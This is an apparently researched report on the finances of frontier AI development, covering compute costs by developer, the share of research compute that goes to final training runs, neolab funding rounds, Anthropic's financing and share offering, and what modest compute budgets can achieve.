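Google and Meta develop frontier models in dedicated divisions, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Both companies own large numbers of chips, but they also use them for other AI applications or rent them to outside customers, and they don't disclose what share of them the frontier division uses. Their total capital expenditure is therefore only a loose upper limit on their frontier AI spending. Epoch AI has estimated that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

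A company that rents chips records the cost as it uses them, while one that owns chips pays most of the cost upfront and spreads it over several years in its accounts. So neither an owner's purchases nor its depreciation charge in a given year is directly comparable to Anthropic's compute bill.

SpaceX's spending on its own models is difficult to estimate for another reason. Its AI business, SpaceXAI, which includes Grok 4's developer, the former xAI, builds its own models but also rents data centre capacity to competitors, including Anthropic and Google. In October 2026 SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, driven by the AI business, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. SpaceXAI's costs include chips that other developers use, so they would overstate what SpaceX spends on its own models.

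Epoch AI's estimates of the three developers' computing capacity at the end of 2025 allow a rough calculation of what it would cost to rent. Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that it began the quarter with 1.19 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, each H100-equivalent cost about $11,000 a year. OpenAI's capacity rose from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025. If its $17.2 billion in payments to Microsoft covered the average of those two figures, it paid about $16,000 for each H100-equivalent.

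| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Yearly cost at $11,000–16,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | $17–25 billion |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | $11–16 billion |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | $7–10 billion |

The last column uses only the central estimate of capacity, so the real uncertainty is much wider, especially for DeepMind and Meta. Google probably pays less than these sums because it designs its own chips. The figures cover research and inference but exclude staff costs. Still, they suggest that the five largest developers were each using compute worth at least several billion dollars a year by the end of 2025.

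### Staff, data and the rest

The clearest breakdowns come from two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI sorted their costs by type. The table shows these costs alongside the less complete figures for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Developer and period | Total costs | Research compute | Compute for customers | Staff | Everything else |
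|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $12.5 billion | $5 billion (estimate) | Up to $2.65 billion | Not separate | $4.8 billion or more, with staff |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $34.0 billion | $10.6 billion (Microsoft only) | $6.0 billion (Microsoft only) | Not separate | $17.3 billion, with staff and other compute |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $4.1 billion (press reports) | $2.7 billion (press reports) | Not separate | $2.9 billion, with staff |
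| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | $17.0 billion | Over $4.5 billion | Under $3 billion | Not separate | $8.0 billion, with staff |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $17.5 billion | $9.9 billion, with customers | Included with research | Not separate | $7.6 billion, with staff |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $314 million | $142 million | $38 million | $48 million | $86 million |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $312 million | $183 million | $9 million | $72 million | $48 million |

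Only the first three rows cover full years. At the same rate over a full year, MiniMax would spend about $420 million and Z.ai about $620 million, each 1–2% of OpenAI's costs in 2025. MiniMax's costs were six times its revenue, and Z.ai's were almost twelve times its revenue.

Research compute was the largest category at both companies, at 45% of costs for MiniMax and 59% for Z.ai. Anthropic spent a similar share, 42%, in 2025. Staff accounted for 15% of costs at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai. These staff shares aren't directly comparable with the 29–49% in the last section, which was a share of the cost of developing one model and included equity. The totals here also cover inference, marketing and administration.

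None of the breakdowns lists data separately. Whatever MiniMax and Z.ai paid outside suppliers for data is probably in the last column, which Epoch AI calculated as a residual. The cost of synthetic data would mostly appear under research compute, because a model produces it on the company's chips.

### How much of the research compute goes into released models

Denain and Wu used the two companies' disclosures to check an earlier Epoch AI finding about OpenAI. They compared each company's research compute spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind its released models.

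Developers pay for a model's compute some months before they release it, so Denain and Wu compared each year of spending with the models released in the 12 months starting one quarter later.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Release period of the models | Final runs' share | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | Includes GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 9.6% | About $480 million |
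| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | January to December 2025 | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% | About $27 million |

OpenAI's final training runs made up about 4% of its total costs in 2024. The share may have been smaller in 2025. If final runs accounted for 9.6% of that year's $10.59 billion in research payments to Microsoft, they cost about $1 billion, or 3% of total costs.

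The companies disclosed what they spent on research compute, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final training runs from the number of operations. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing a chip utilisation and a price per chip-hour from a range. The prices were mostly between $1.50 and $3. If a company had not published enough to work out the number of operations for a model, Denain and Wu drew that from a range too.

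They applied the same price and utilisation to every model within a run, because these inputs depend largely on the market and the period. Drawing them separately for each model would have let high and low errors partly cancel out in the total, making the result look more certain than it is. They also avoided counting a base model twice when the company released both it and a fine-tuned version.

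MiniMax's share depends heavily on the estimated training cost of a single video model, Hailuo 02, which has a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. The top of that range is over a third of MiniMax's research compute spending. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4–23.5%. Denain and Wu treat this as a lower bound because they removed the final runs of the Hailuo models but couldn't remove the research behind them.

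Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax are also inconsistent. Denain and Wu give $141 million of research compute for the four quarters to September 2025, while the breakdown by type gives $142 million for only the last three. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent nothing on research compute in late 2024. If the second figure is correct and MiniMax spent as much in the missing quarter as it averaged in the other three, the total would be $189 million and the share spent on final runs would fall to 17%.

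Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025, and $183 million of that seems to have come in the second half. Spending was rising so steeply that Z.ai was probably already paying for models that came out after the release period ended, which would make final runs' share of spending look too low. But its disclosed figure covers only fees paid to outside compute suppliers, not the equipment it owns and leases. Counting that equipment would increase the research total and lower the share.

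The shares also measure dollars rather than operations, and experiments have lower utilisation because of idle time between jobs, debugging and failures. Suppose that final runs achieve 35% utilisation and everything else 15%. OpenAI's final runs, at 9.6% of spending, would then account for 20% of the operations. Multiplying the FLOP of a final run by ten to estimate a company's research FLOP could therefore give a figure twice as high as it should be.

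None of these problems is large enough to overturn the main result, that final runs take a minority of the money.

### What the rest of the research compute buys

Most of the money goes to experiments to find out what works. Many ideas that help small models do nothing for large ones, so researchers have to repeat the promising tests at larger sizes. Each test costs little compared with the final run, but there are many of them. A company that runs 500 experiments, each 1% of the size of the final run, has spent as much as five final runs would cost.

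Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the relationship between researchers and compute with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here means the work of both people and AI systems. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so adding more of one helps little when the other is scarce. According to the formula, doubling the compute with the same staff speeds up progress by 37%. With a tenth of the compute, the same staff would progress at 35% of the speed.

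If the formula is right, a company gets the most progress for its money by spending 55% on labour and 45% on compute. But research compute was 75% of MiniMax's combined spending on research compute and staff, and 72% of Z.ai's, even counting every employee as a researcher. The formula's exponents are uncertain, and these figures suggest that compute may matter more than they imply. Another possible explanation is that the companies couldn't hire as many good researchers as they wanted.

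Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly report how they allocate their compute, and includes some of the company's own figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026. One week may not be typical, but if the same share applied to the first half of the year, safety work would have used at least $270 million of compute in that period.

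In the same week, research that AI systems carried out themselves took about 12%. A company that uses AI agents as researchers pays for them through its compute bill, which makes spending on labour and compute harder to separate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month, measured at the prices OpenAI charges customers rather than at what the use costs OpenAI. Growth at this rate can't last long, as it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year.

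The growth of research compute also makes it harder to estimate how much AI speeds up research. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share is below 50%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test their additional ideas, and in this view part of the acceleration comes from the extra compute.

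### Can followers skip the experiments?

If most research compute goes toward finding out what works, a company that already knows should be able to spend much less. If Z.ai had needed only its final runs, its bill for the year would have been about $27 million instead of $216 million.

Followers can learn from the leaders by reading their publications, hearing rumours, studying how a released model behaves, or training on its outputs. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because a follower can then concentrate on it. Denain and Wu reason that a follower should therefore put a larger share of its research compute into final runs than a leader does.

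MiniMax fits this prediction, at 22.6% compared with OpenAI's 9.6%. It also had a lot of help from a stronger model, Claude. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign, more than the Chinese developers DeepSeek or Moonshot had.

Z.ai doesn't fit, at 12.3%. It may also have trained on the outputs of stronger models, since Andon Labs found in a test that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence, because GLM-5 could have learned to do so from AI-generated text on the web. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax looks much like Z.ai.

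Olmo 3's final runs took 18% of its chip-hours, a share between those of Z.ai and MiniMax. Its developer is also a follower, but the share is in chip-hours rather than dollars and covers one family of models rather than a company's whole programme. Four cases measured in two ways can't show how much exploration followers avoid, particularly when the uncertainty in MiniMax's share alone covers most of the difference between the cases.

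The share of spending that goes to final runs may also fail to show how much a follower saves by skipping work that a leader paid for. The follower could spend the savings on other experiments, perhaps to find methods that suit its smaller budget or to develop a product that the leaders don't offer. Its share would then look like a leader's.

OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on exploration, meaning research compute outside final training runs. The equivalent was about $190 million at Z.ai and $110 million at MiniMax, or 24 and 41 times less. Their final runs were also 15 to 18 times cheaper than OpenAI's, so most of the difference comes from doing everything on a smaller scale. For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on exploration, Z.ai about seven, and MiniMax between three and four.

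## What does startup funding buy, and how do startups reach frontier budgets?

A typical startup's seed round would pay for less than an hour of computing at a frontier developer. The median round was about $4 million at the end of 2025, according to Stealth Agents, which cites the private-company data provider PitchBook. Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter ran at about $40 billion a year, or $4.6 million an hour.

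Many startups begin with less, from an accelerator, which gives very young companies a small investment and a few months of advice. Y Combinator, the best known, set its standard investment at $500,000 in 2022, enough to cover Anthropic's spending for seven minutes. Y Combinator gets 7% of the company for $125,000 of this. The other $375,000 converts into shares at the next round that sets a share price, on the best terms the company has given other early investors.

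For the second quarter of 2026, Altshare puts the typical seed round at $5.0 million and the typical Series A at $10.3 million. The median Series A for AI companies was $19.7 million, which would pay for a little over four hours of Anthropic's compute.

How much a startup can raise depends on what investors think it is worth:

share of the company sold = size of round ÷ valuation after the round

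In the last quarter of 2025, the median valuation was $24 million after a seed round and $78.7 million after a Series A, according to records from Carta, another data provider (Dowd, 2026, *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations*). A company that raises $4 million at a $24 million valuation sells 17% of itself. Founders are usually reluctant to sell much more than a fifth at once, because they will have to sell more later. To raise $1 billion without selling more than a fifth, a startup needs a valuation of at least $5 billion.

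### First rounds of a billion dollars

A few AI research startups get such valuations before they have a product. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026. By December it had raised $1.2 billion in seed funding, 300 times the median seed round. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) reports a staff of 43, so the company raised about $28 million per employee.

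Mirendil, whose founders include former Google DeepMind and Anthropic researchers, raised a $200 million seed round in June 2026 and a $1 billion Series A in November (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). Flapping Airplanes, a lab with "a couple dozen people", raised $180 million in January and $1 billion in October (Rojas, 2026, *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*). Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors, raised $110 million in November (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*).

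Five other startups belong in the same group:

- Thinking Machines Lab, under OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised a $2 billion seed round in 2025.
- Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, raised $2 billion in October 2025.
- AMI Labs, under Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026.
- Ineffable Intelligence, a London company under the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in 2026.
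- Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever helped to start, raised $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025.

The table below uses $3 billion as the total raised by Safe Superintelligence, which may be out of date. Rojas gives $8 billion, but that could mean either everything the company has raised or Nvidia's investment in it. The table keeps the lower figure because of this ambiguity and because the $32 billion valuation listed beside the $8 billion dates from the 2025 round.

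The table converts each round into chip-hours at $2.35 each, the price of an H100 on a one-year contract in March 2026. It also shows how long the money would last at Anthropic's current rate of compute spending. Most of these startups don't yet serve customers, so the last column counts only research compute, at half of the $40 billion.

| Round | Amount | H100-hours | Time at $40 billion a year | Time at $20 billion a year |
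|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator's standard investment | $0.5 million | 0.2 million | 7 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Median seed round | $4 million | 1.7 million | 53 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| Typical Series A | $10.3 million | 4.4 million | 2.3 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Noeri | $110 million | 47 million | 1 day | 2 days |
| Mirendil, seed | $200 million | 85 million | 1.8 days | 3.7 days |
| Mirendil, Series A | $1 billion | 426 million | 9 days | 18 days |
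| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | 438 million | 9 days | 19 days |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 468 million | 10 days | 20 days |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 511 million | 11 days | 22 days |
| Thinking Machines Lab; Reflection AI | $2 billion each | 851 million each | 18 days each | 37 days each |
| Safe Superintelligence, two rounds | $3 billion | 1,277 million | 27 days | 55 days |

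The research share may be higher than half. Epoch AI estimates that it was 60% of Anthropic's compute in 2025, which would shorten every time in the last column by a sixth. The smallest startups would get fewer chip-hours than the table shows, because they are more likely to pay posted prices. At $3.99 an hour, the median seed round buys 1.0 million hours rather than 1.7 million.

A check that doesn't use Anthropic's accounts gives a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which supply 41 million chip-hours a day. Discovery Loop's 511 million chip-hours would run that fleet for twelve and a half days.

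No startup would spend its money that way. If Discovery Loop makes its $1.2 billion last 24 months, it can spend $600 million a year, which is about equal to Z.ai's annualized total costs in early 2025 and more than the $433 million Anthropic spent on compute in 2023. Dean's statement that the company already runs experiments on the scale of "much larger organizations" is plausible on this budget, although he gives no figures. The round would pay for the chip-hours in Grok 4's final training run twice, with little left for the research needed to work out how to do such a run.

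These startups are called "neolabs". Rojas cites a June 2026 count of more than 40 that had together raised over $40 billion since 2024, and a narrower count of 29 that had raised $23 billion. By the wider count, they have raised about as much in two years as Anthropic now spends on compute in one year.

Rounds of $100 million or more also take up much of the money available to young companies. They accounted for 87.5% of US venture investment in the first half of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars*, which draws on PitchBook data. Neville (2026) reported in *The venture market shifted in the first half of the year* that seed funding among the companies Carta tracks fell by nearly half to $3.8 billion in the same period. Discovery Loop's round alone equals almost a third of that. Dakota, a data provider for investment firms, cites Ineffable's $1.1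 billion "seed" round as a sign that a round's name no longer indicates much about its size.

### Why investors pay for eleven days of the frontier

An investor can back one of these companies without expecting it to match Anthropic's spending, because its method may need less. Flapping Airplanes wants to train large models on less data and to keep chips busy by running several kinds of work on them at once. Its co-founder Asher Spector argues that getting 10% more performance from every chip would be worth a great deal. At Anthropic's current rate of spending, it would save about $3.6 billion a year, more than half of the $6 billion valuation investors gave Flapping Airplanes.

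Discovery Loop and Mirendil are betting instead that AI agents can do most of the work of a research team. Dean reports more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and at least ten times the productivity per person that his colleagues have seen elsewhere. The company measured this itself, "based on various metrics". Discovery Loop's $600 million a year would buy a thirty-third of Anthropic's research compute, even if all of it went on chips. Under Greenblatt's formula from the last section, having that much less compute slows progress 4.8-fold, while ten times the research labour speeds it up 3.5-fold. Even with the tenfold productivity gain and as many researchers as Anthropic, Discovery Loop would progress more slowly, and it has fewer researchers.

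The gap matters less to a company with a narrower goal. Noeri adapts AI systems to a customer's tasks by changing the instructions, the tools and the choice of model for each step, and it trains models only where that is worthwhile. It can use other companies' frontier models for the hard steps. Its co-founder Yejin Choi told Bloomberg that a small model that had learned to use other models beat GPT-5 in work with a Stanford microbiology and immunology team. Mirendil's research platform also runs Anthropic's and OpenAI's models alongside its own. Both companies avoid the cost of building a frontier model but depend on suppliers that may compete with them.

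Investors also back startups for the people in them. A few researchers from a leading laboratory can raise money on their reputation and a technical idea. If the idea fails, a larger company may still want to hire them.

A startup can reward its early investors well before its research succeeds, because the next investors may pay more for the shares. Flapping Airplanes had a valuation of $1.5 billion in January 2026 and $6 billion in October. If the second figure includes the new $1 billion, the older shares had risen 3.3-fold in nine months. An investor can sell some of them in a later round, or hold on for a very large and unlikely success. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May 2026, so a company bought at $6 billion needs only a 0.6% chance of doing as well to justify the price. If later rounds dilute the investor's stake by half, it needs 1.2%. (This ignores the years of waiting, and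 any smaller success.)

### The case against, and how earlier entrants fared

The argument from small odds holds only if the startup can keep raising money, at rising valuations, until its method works. A final training run like Grok 4's cost $490 million in 2025. If the cost of a frontier run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, a startup that takes two years to develop its method will need about $6 billion for the equivalent run. The method also has to stay secret. If Anthropic learned how to get 10% more out of each chip, it would gain the $3.6 billion a year, and Flapping Airplanes would gain nothing unless it had sold the knowledge.

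Few of these companies have another source of income. Fewer than 35% of the neolabs in a study that Rojas cites sell anything. The public case for Mirendil's $1 billion rests mostly on one low-cost model it trained in 2026.

Investors who back a startup for its talent can make money even if it never becomes a frontier developer. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to build frontier models. Nine months later Microsoft hired two of its co-founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. In 2024 Amazon hired the leaders of Adept, which had raised $350 million the year before. That same year Google rehired the founders of Character.AI and reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the deal, well above the startup's last valuation of $1 billion.

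Researchers can also leave. Safe Superintelligence lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta in 2025, and two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Safe Superintelligence has published no research and released no product. Thinking Machines Lab has a training service, Tinker, and a model, Inkling. According to a source that Rojas cites, Thinking Machines Lab's annualized revenue passed $100 million in September 2026. That is substantial for a company of its age. If its $2 billion seed round has to last two years, revenue at that rate adds a tenth to its annual budget of $1 billion.

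xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is the clearest case of an entrant reaching the frontier. It raised $12 billion in 2024 alone, built its own data centre, and is now part of SpaceX. Its example is little evidence that a billion dollars is enough.

### From first funding to a frontier budget

OpenAI and Anthropic both started with funding that would be modest for a well-funded neolab today. The table lists their main funding as the companies announced it, except for figures marked as press reports. The figures for the two largest private rounds, both from 2026, come from Your AI Reference (2026).

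| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | Pledges of $1 billion, of which donors gave about $135 million over several years | Not yet founded |
| 2019 | $1 billion from Microsoft | Not yet founded |
| 2021 | More from Microsoft, reportedly $2 billion | Series A, $124 million |
| 2022 | | Series B, $580 million |
| 2023 | More from Microsoft, reportedly $10 billion over several years | Series C, $450 million; up to $4 billion from Amazon and, reportedly, $2 billion from Google |
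| 2024 | $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation | A further $4 billion from Amazon |
| 2025 | $40 billion at $300 billion | $3.5 billion at $61.5 billion, then $13 billion at $183 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $122 billion at $852 billion | $30 billion at $380 billion, then $65 billion at $965 billion |
| November 2026 | | Share offering and private sale, $117.6 billion |

The entries can't be reliably totalled, because suppliers pay some of these sums in instalments and a later round may include money promised earlier.

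Anthropic's first two rounds came to $704 million, much less than Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion seed round. That was enough because reaching the frontier cost less then. In 2023, $1.2 billion would have covered Anthropic's compute for almost three years, and now it covers eleven days.

OpenAI and Anthropic reached frontier budgets without selling most of their equity. OpenAI sold 14% of the company in its $122 billion round and Anthropic sold 7% in its $65 billion round, both less than the 17% sold in the median seed round. The rounds grew because the valuations did, and the valuations grew with revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. A startup following the same path therefore needs a product to sell, or investors who expect it to have one soon.

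Anthropic's revenue covered 96% of its operating costs over the first nine months of 2026, up from less than half in 2025. OpenAI's revenue covered 38% of its costs in 2025, and its operating loss that year was more than half the size of the $40 billion funding round it had announced in March.

### Money from the companies that sell the chips

Before they had much revenue, both companies relied on their suppliers. Small startups can do the same through cloud credits, which are vouchers for computing on a supplier's machines. Google has offered young AI companies up to $350,000 in credits over two years. Credits don't dilute the founders' shares, but they usually expire and can't be used to pay salaries. Once a startup has built its software around one supplier's systems, switching to another is expensive.

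At a larger scale, the supplier buys shares and the startup promises to buy computing. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026. It then invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. By October the total was $18 billion, according to Amazon's quarterly report, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is consistent with AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which says Amazon could still invest $15 billion. In return, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036.

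Part of Amazon's investment in Anthropic comes back to Amazon as sales. Anthropic still gets both capacity and cash, while Amazon gets a customer and a share of any gain. According to AllMind, Amazon raised the book value of its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, several times what it had paid for them.

Suppliers also lend to startups. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes from the chip company Broadcom that cover Anthropic's rent on chips. The interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, so at 9% a year, each $1 billion left unpaid for five years grows to $1.54 billion. Google can tie a further $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue.

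Outside lenders can also finance the cost. Augment describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic, reportedly to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. Broadcom is also involved, and the deal may overlap with its $42 billion of notes, so the two sums shouldn't be added.

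The new startups have the same kinds of backers. Nvidia has invested in Mirendil, Noeri and Flapping Airplanes, and Alphabet has invested in Discovery Loop. Google has invested in Mirendil and also supplies its cloud computing. A laboratory that makes chips more useful could be valuable to any of these investors, even if it never earns much itself.

### Convertible notes, cash and the share offering

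A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares, usually at the company's next funding round or when it lists on a stock exchange. It lets an investor put in money before agreeing on a valuation. Anthropic raised much of its money this way. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats the notes as already converted in practice, so Anthropic is unlikely to have to repay them in cash.

Published figures for Anthropic's cash differ because they are from different dates and include different things. Tully gives $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, from a prospectus with accounts to 30 June 2026. Mowshowitz gives $131 billion on hand, out of $141 billion raised. Nolan, citing the amended prospectus, reports $146.6 billion in liquidity on 30 September, which includes money Anthropic could borrow through a credit line.

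On the first two figures, Anthropic had used up only $10–19 billion of its investors' money by the time it filed. That is a rough measure of what it cost investors, net of customer payments, to take a startup to the frontier. It excludes share-based pay and the obligations to suppliers that Anthropic has yet to meet. It also doesn't show that $19 billion would have been enough to start with, since suppliers sign contracts of this size only with companies that have much more money behind them. Before the filing, PitchBook wrote that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion, which seems to count all the money raised as spent, and that the company had yet to generate any cumulative free cash flow (cash from operations after capital expenditure). Tully puts free cash flow at about $3.45 billion for the first half of 2026 alone.

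Anthropic then sold shares to the public. On 17 November 2026, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Investors wanted more, and by the time trading began two days later, the offering had grown to 980 million shares at $83 each. That sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks that ran the offering also used their full option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion.

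Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this before fees, and existing shareholders who sold received the rest. Anthropic (2026) also reported a private sale of $26.0 billion in non-voting shares at the same price. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC, all of which make or supply AI hardware or computing. The combined $117.6 billion would pay for almost three years of Anthropic's compute at its third-quarter rate. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for its own offering, according to AllMind, but said it might take a while.

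### Is money the limit on growth?

If frontier spending keeps growing several-fold a year, even sums like these will run out quickly. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) nevertheless concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to buying more compute. It uses Anthropic as a test case, starting in November 2025, during a quarter in which the company earned about $2 billion. The largest developers were planning infrastructure that would cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits and possibly more than they could raise themselves.

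The deals with Amazon, Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone help explain why. A developer doesn't have to raise the full price of its chips if a supplier or lender buys them and charges rent. The share offering came three months after the study and further supports its conclusion. But Anthropic is a favourable case, because its revenue was growing faster than almost anyone had expected. A developer with the same plans but without that growth would have found it harder to get the same terms.

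A panel hosted by The Information came to the opposite view, that capital rather than compute is the main bottleneck. The speakers were executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which borrow to build data centres and rent them to AI developers. These companies have an interest in attracting lenders, but they also know how hard it is to borrow. The two views could both be right if Anthropic has little trouble paying for compute because companies like these take on the debt. Even the largest cloud companies are running short of spare cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

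In November 2026, the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, warned that borrowing for AI had become circular and opaque. The largest cloud companies now borrow heavily by issuing bonds. The Bank thinks that such financing makes stress in one part of the system more likely to spread to others, and that share prices depend on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

Google and Broadcom illustrate the problem because they are among Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and sources of credit. If Anthropic's revenue fell short, they could lose on their shares, sales and loans at the same time, and would have less to invest in anyone else. Epoch AI's conclusion and the Bank's warning can both be right, because the first concerns the next stage of growth and the second concerns what happens if that growth is unprofitable.

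A sudden shortage of money would probably hurt the new startups first. Anthropic's liquidity at the end of September, including its credit line, and the proceeds of its offering total about $264 billion. That would cover almost four years of operating costs at the third-quarter rate without any revenue, though long-term compute contracts would use up a growing part of the money. A new startup that plans to spend its round in two years has to raise the next one under whatever market conditions exist then, from many of the same investors and suppliers.

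## How far can a modest annual budget go?

A team that can spend $10 million a year on compute can usually match the frontier of one or two years earlier, and it can get closer in a narrow field. The table gives at least one example for each budget size. It leaves out salaries, which in a small project can cost more than the chips. Where the developer hasn't published a cost, the estimate uses the March 2026 rental price of $2.35 per H100-hour.

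| Compute budget | Example | Compute cost | Capability at release | Distance from the frontier then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | SERA, January 2026 | $0.7 million for a year's use of 32 chips | Solved about 54% of a set of real software problems | About 11 months |
| $1–10 million | Mirendil-Base, October 2026 | Under $10 million | Second to Kimi K3 at predicting unfamiliar code | Unknown, as the test had no closed models |
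| $10–100 million | Olmo 3, November 2025 | About $20 million, without synthetic data | Similar to OpenAI's o1 in contest mathematics, weaker in science | 11–17 months |
| $10–100 million | Apertus, September 2025 | $12–21 million, final run only | Slightly below GPT-3.5 on general knowledge | Almost three years |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Kimi K3, mid-2026 | Unpublished, probably in this range | Fourth of 580 models on a combined index | 95 days |

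### Under $1 million

$1 million rents 49 H100s for a year at $2.35 per GPU-hour. At 35% utilisation, they complete about 5 × 10²³ operations, somewhat more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

Training from scratch on this budget produces small models. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a group that trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on one chip at a time, with each contributor passing the unfinished model to the next. The model was trained on 5.4 billion tokens, while Llama 3.1 was trained on about 2,900 times as many. *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, describes a common way to waste a larger sum. A team gets 100 H100s for three months, worth about $0.5 million, picks a model size arbitrarily, and six months later has a model that nobody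 uses.

A small team gets much further by starting from an open-weight model. Dettmers (2026) describes how five researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built the coding agent SERA with 32 chips, while other developers used hundreds. They started from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and trained it on coding work produced by Z.ai's GLM models. SERA solved about 54% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in published software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed that score in February 2025, and by January 2026 the best closed model solved about 80%. The $0.7 million excludes what Alibaba and Z.ai spent on the models SERA depends on.

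### Mirendil-Base and other projects under $10 million

In October 2026 Mirendil reported that one researcher, working with AI agents, had pre-trained a large coding model in three and a half months for under $10 million. This figure covers more expenses than most such figures do. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), it includes the cost of using the agents, data processing and preliminary experiments as well as the final pre-training run.

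The researcher decided which ideas to try and which results to trust. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed failures. 凤凰网's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) reports that the project started without an existing training framework and used only public data, such as web pages and code from GitHub. Mirendil states that it bought no data and used neither distillation nor synthetic data. It gives the model's size only as a range of 100 to 500 billion parameters.

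Mirendil tested how well Mirendil-Base predicts code in seven outside repositories. It measured cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what actually comes next. Kimi K3 scored 0.193 and Mirendil-Base 0.222. GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Nvidia's Nemotron-550B-Base did worse, according to *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队* (杨, 2026).

The gap to Kimi K3 is probably wider than the scores show. 凤凰网 points out that post-training tends to make a model worse at plain prediction, and unlike Mirendil-Base, Kimi K3 had been post-trained. Mirendil also ran the test itself and included no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A model that predicts code well still needs post-training before it can reliably fix a bug, and the $10 million excludes that stage.

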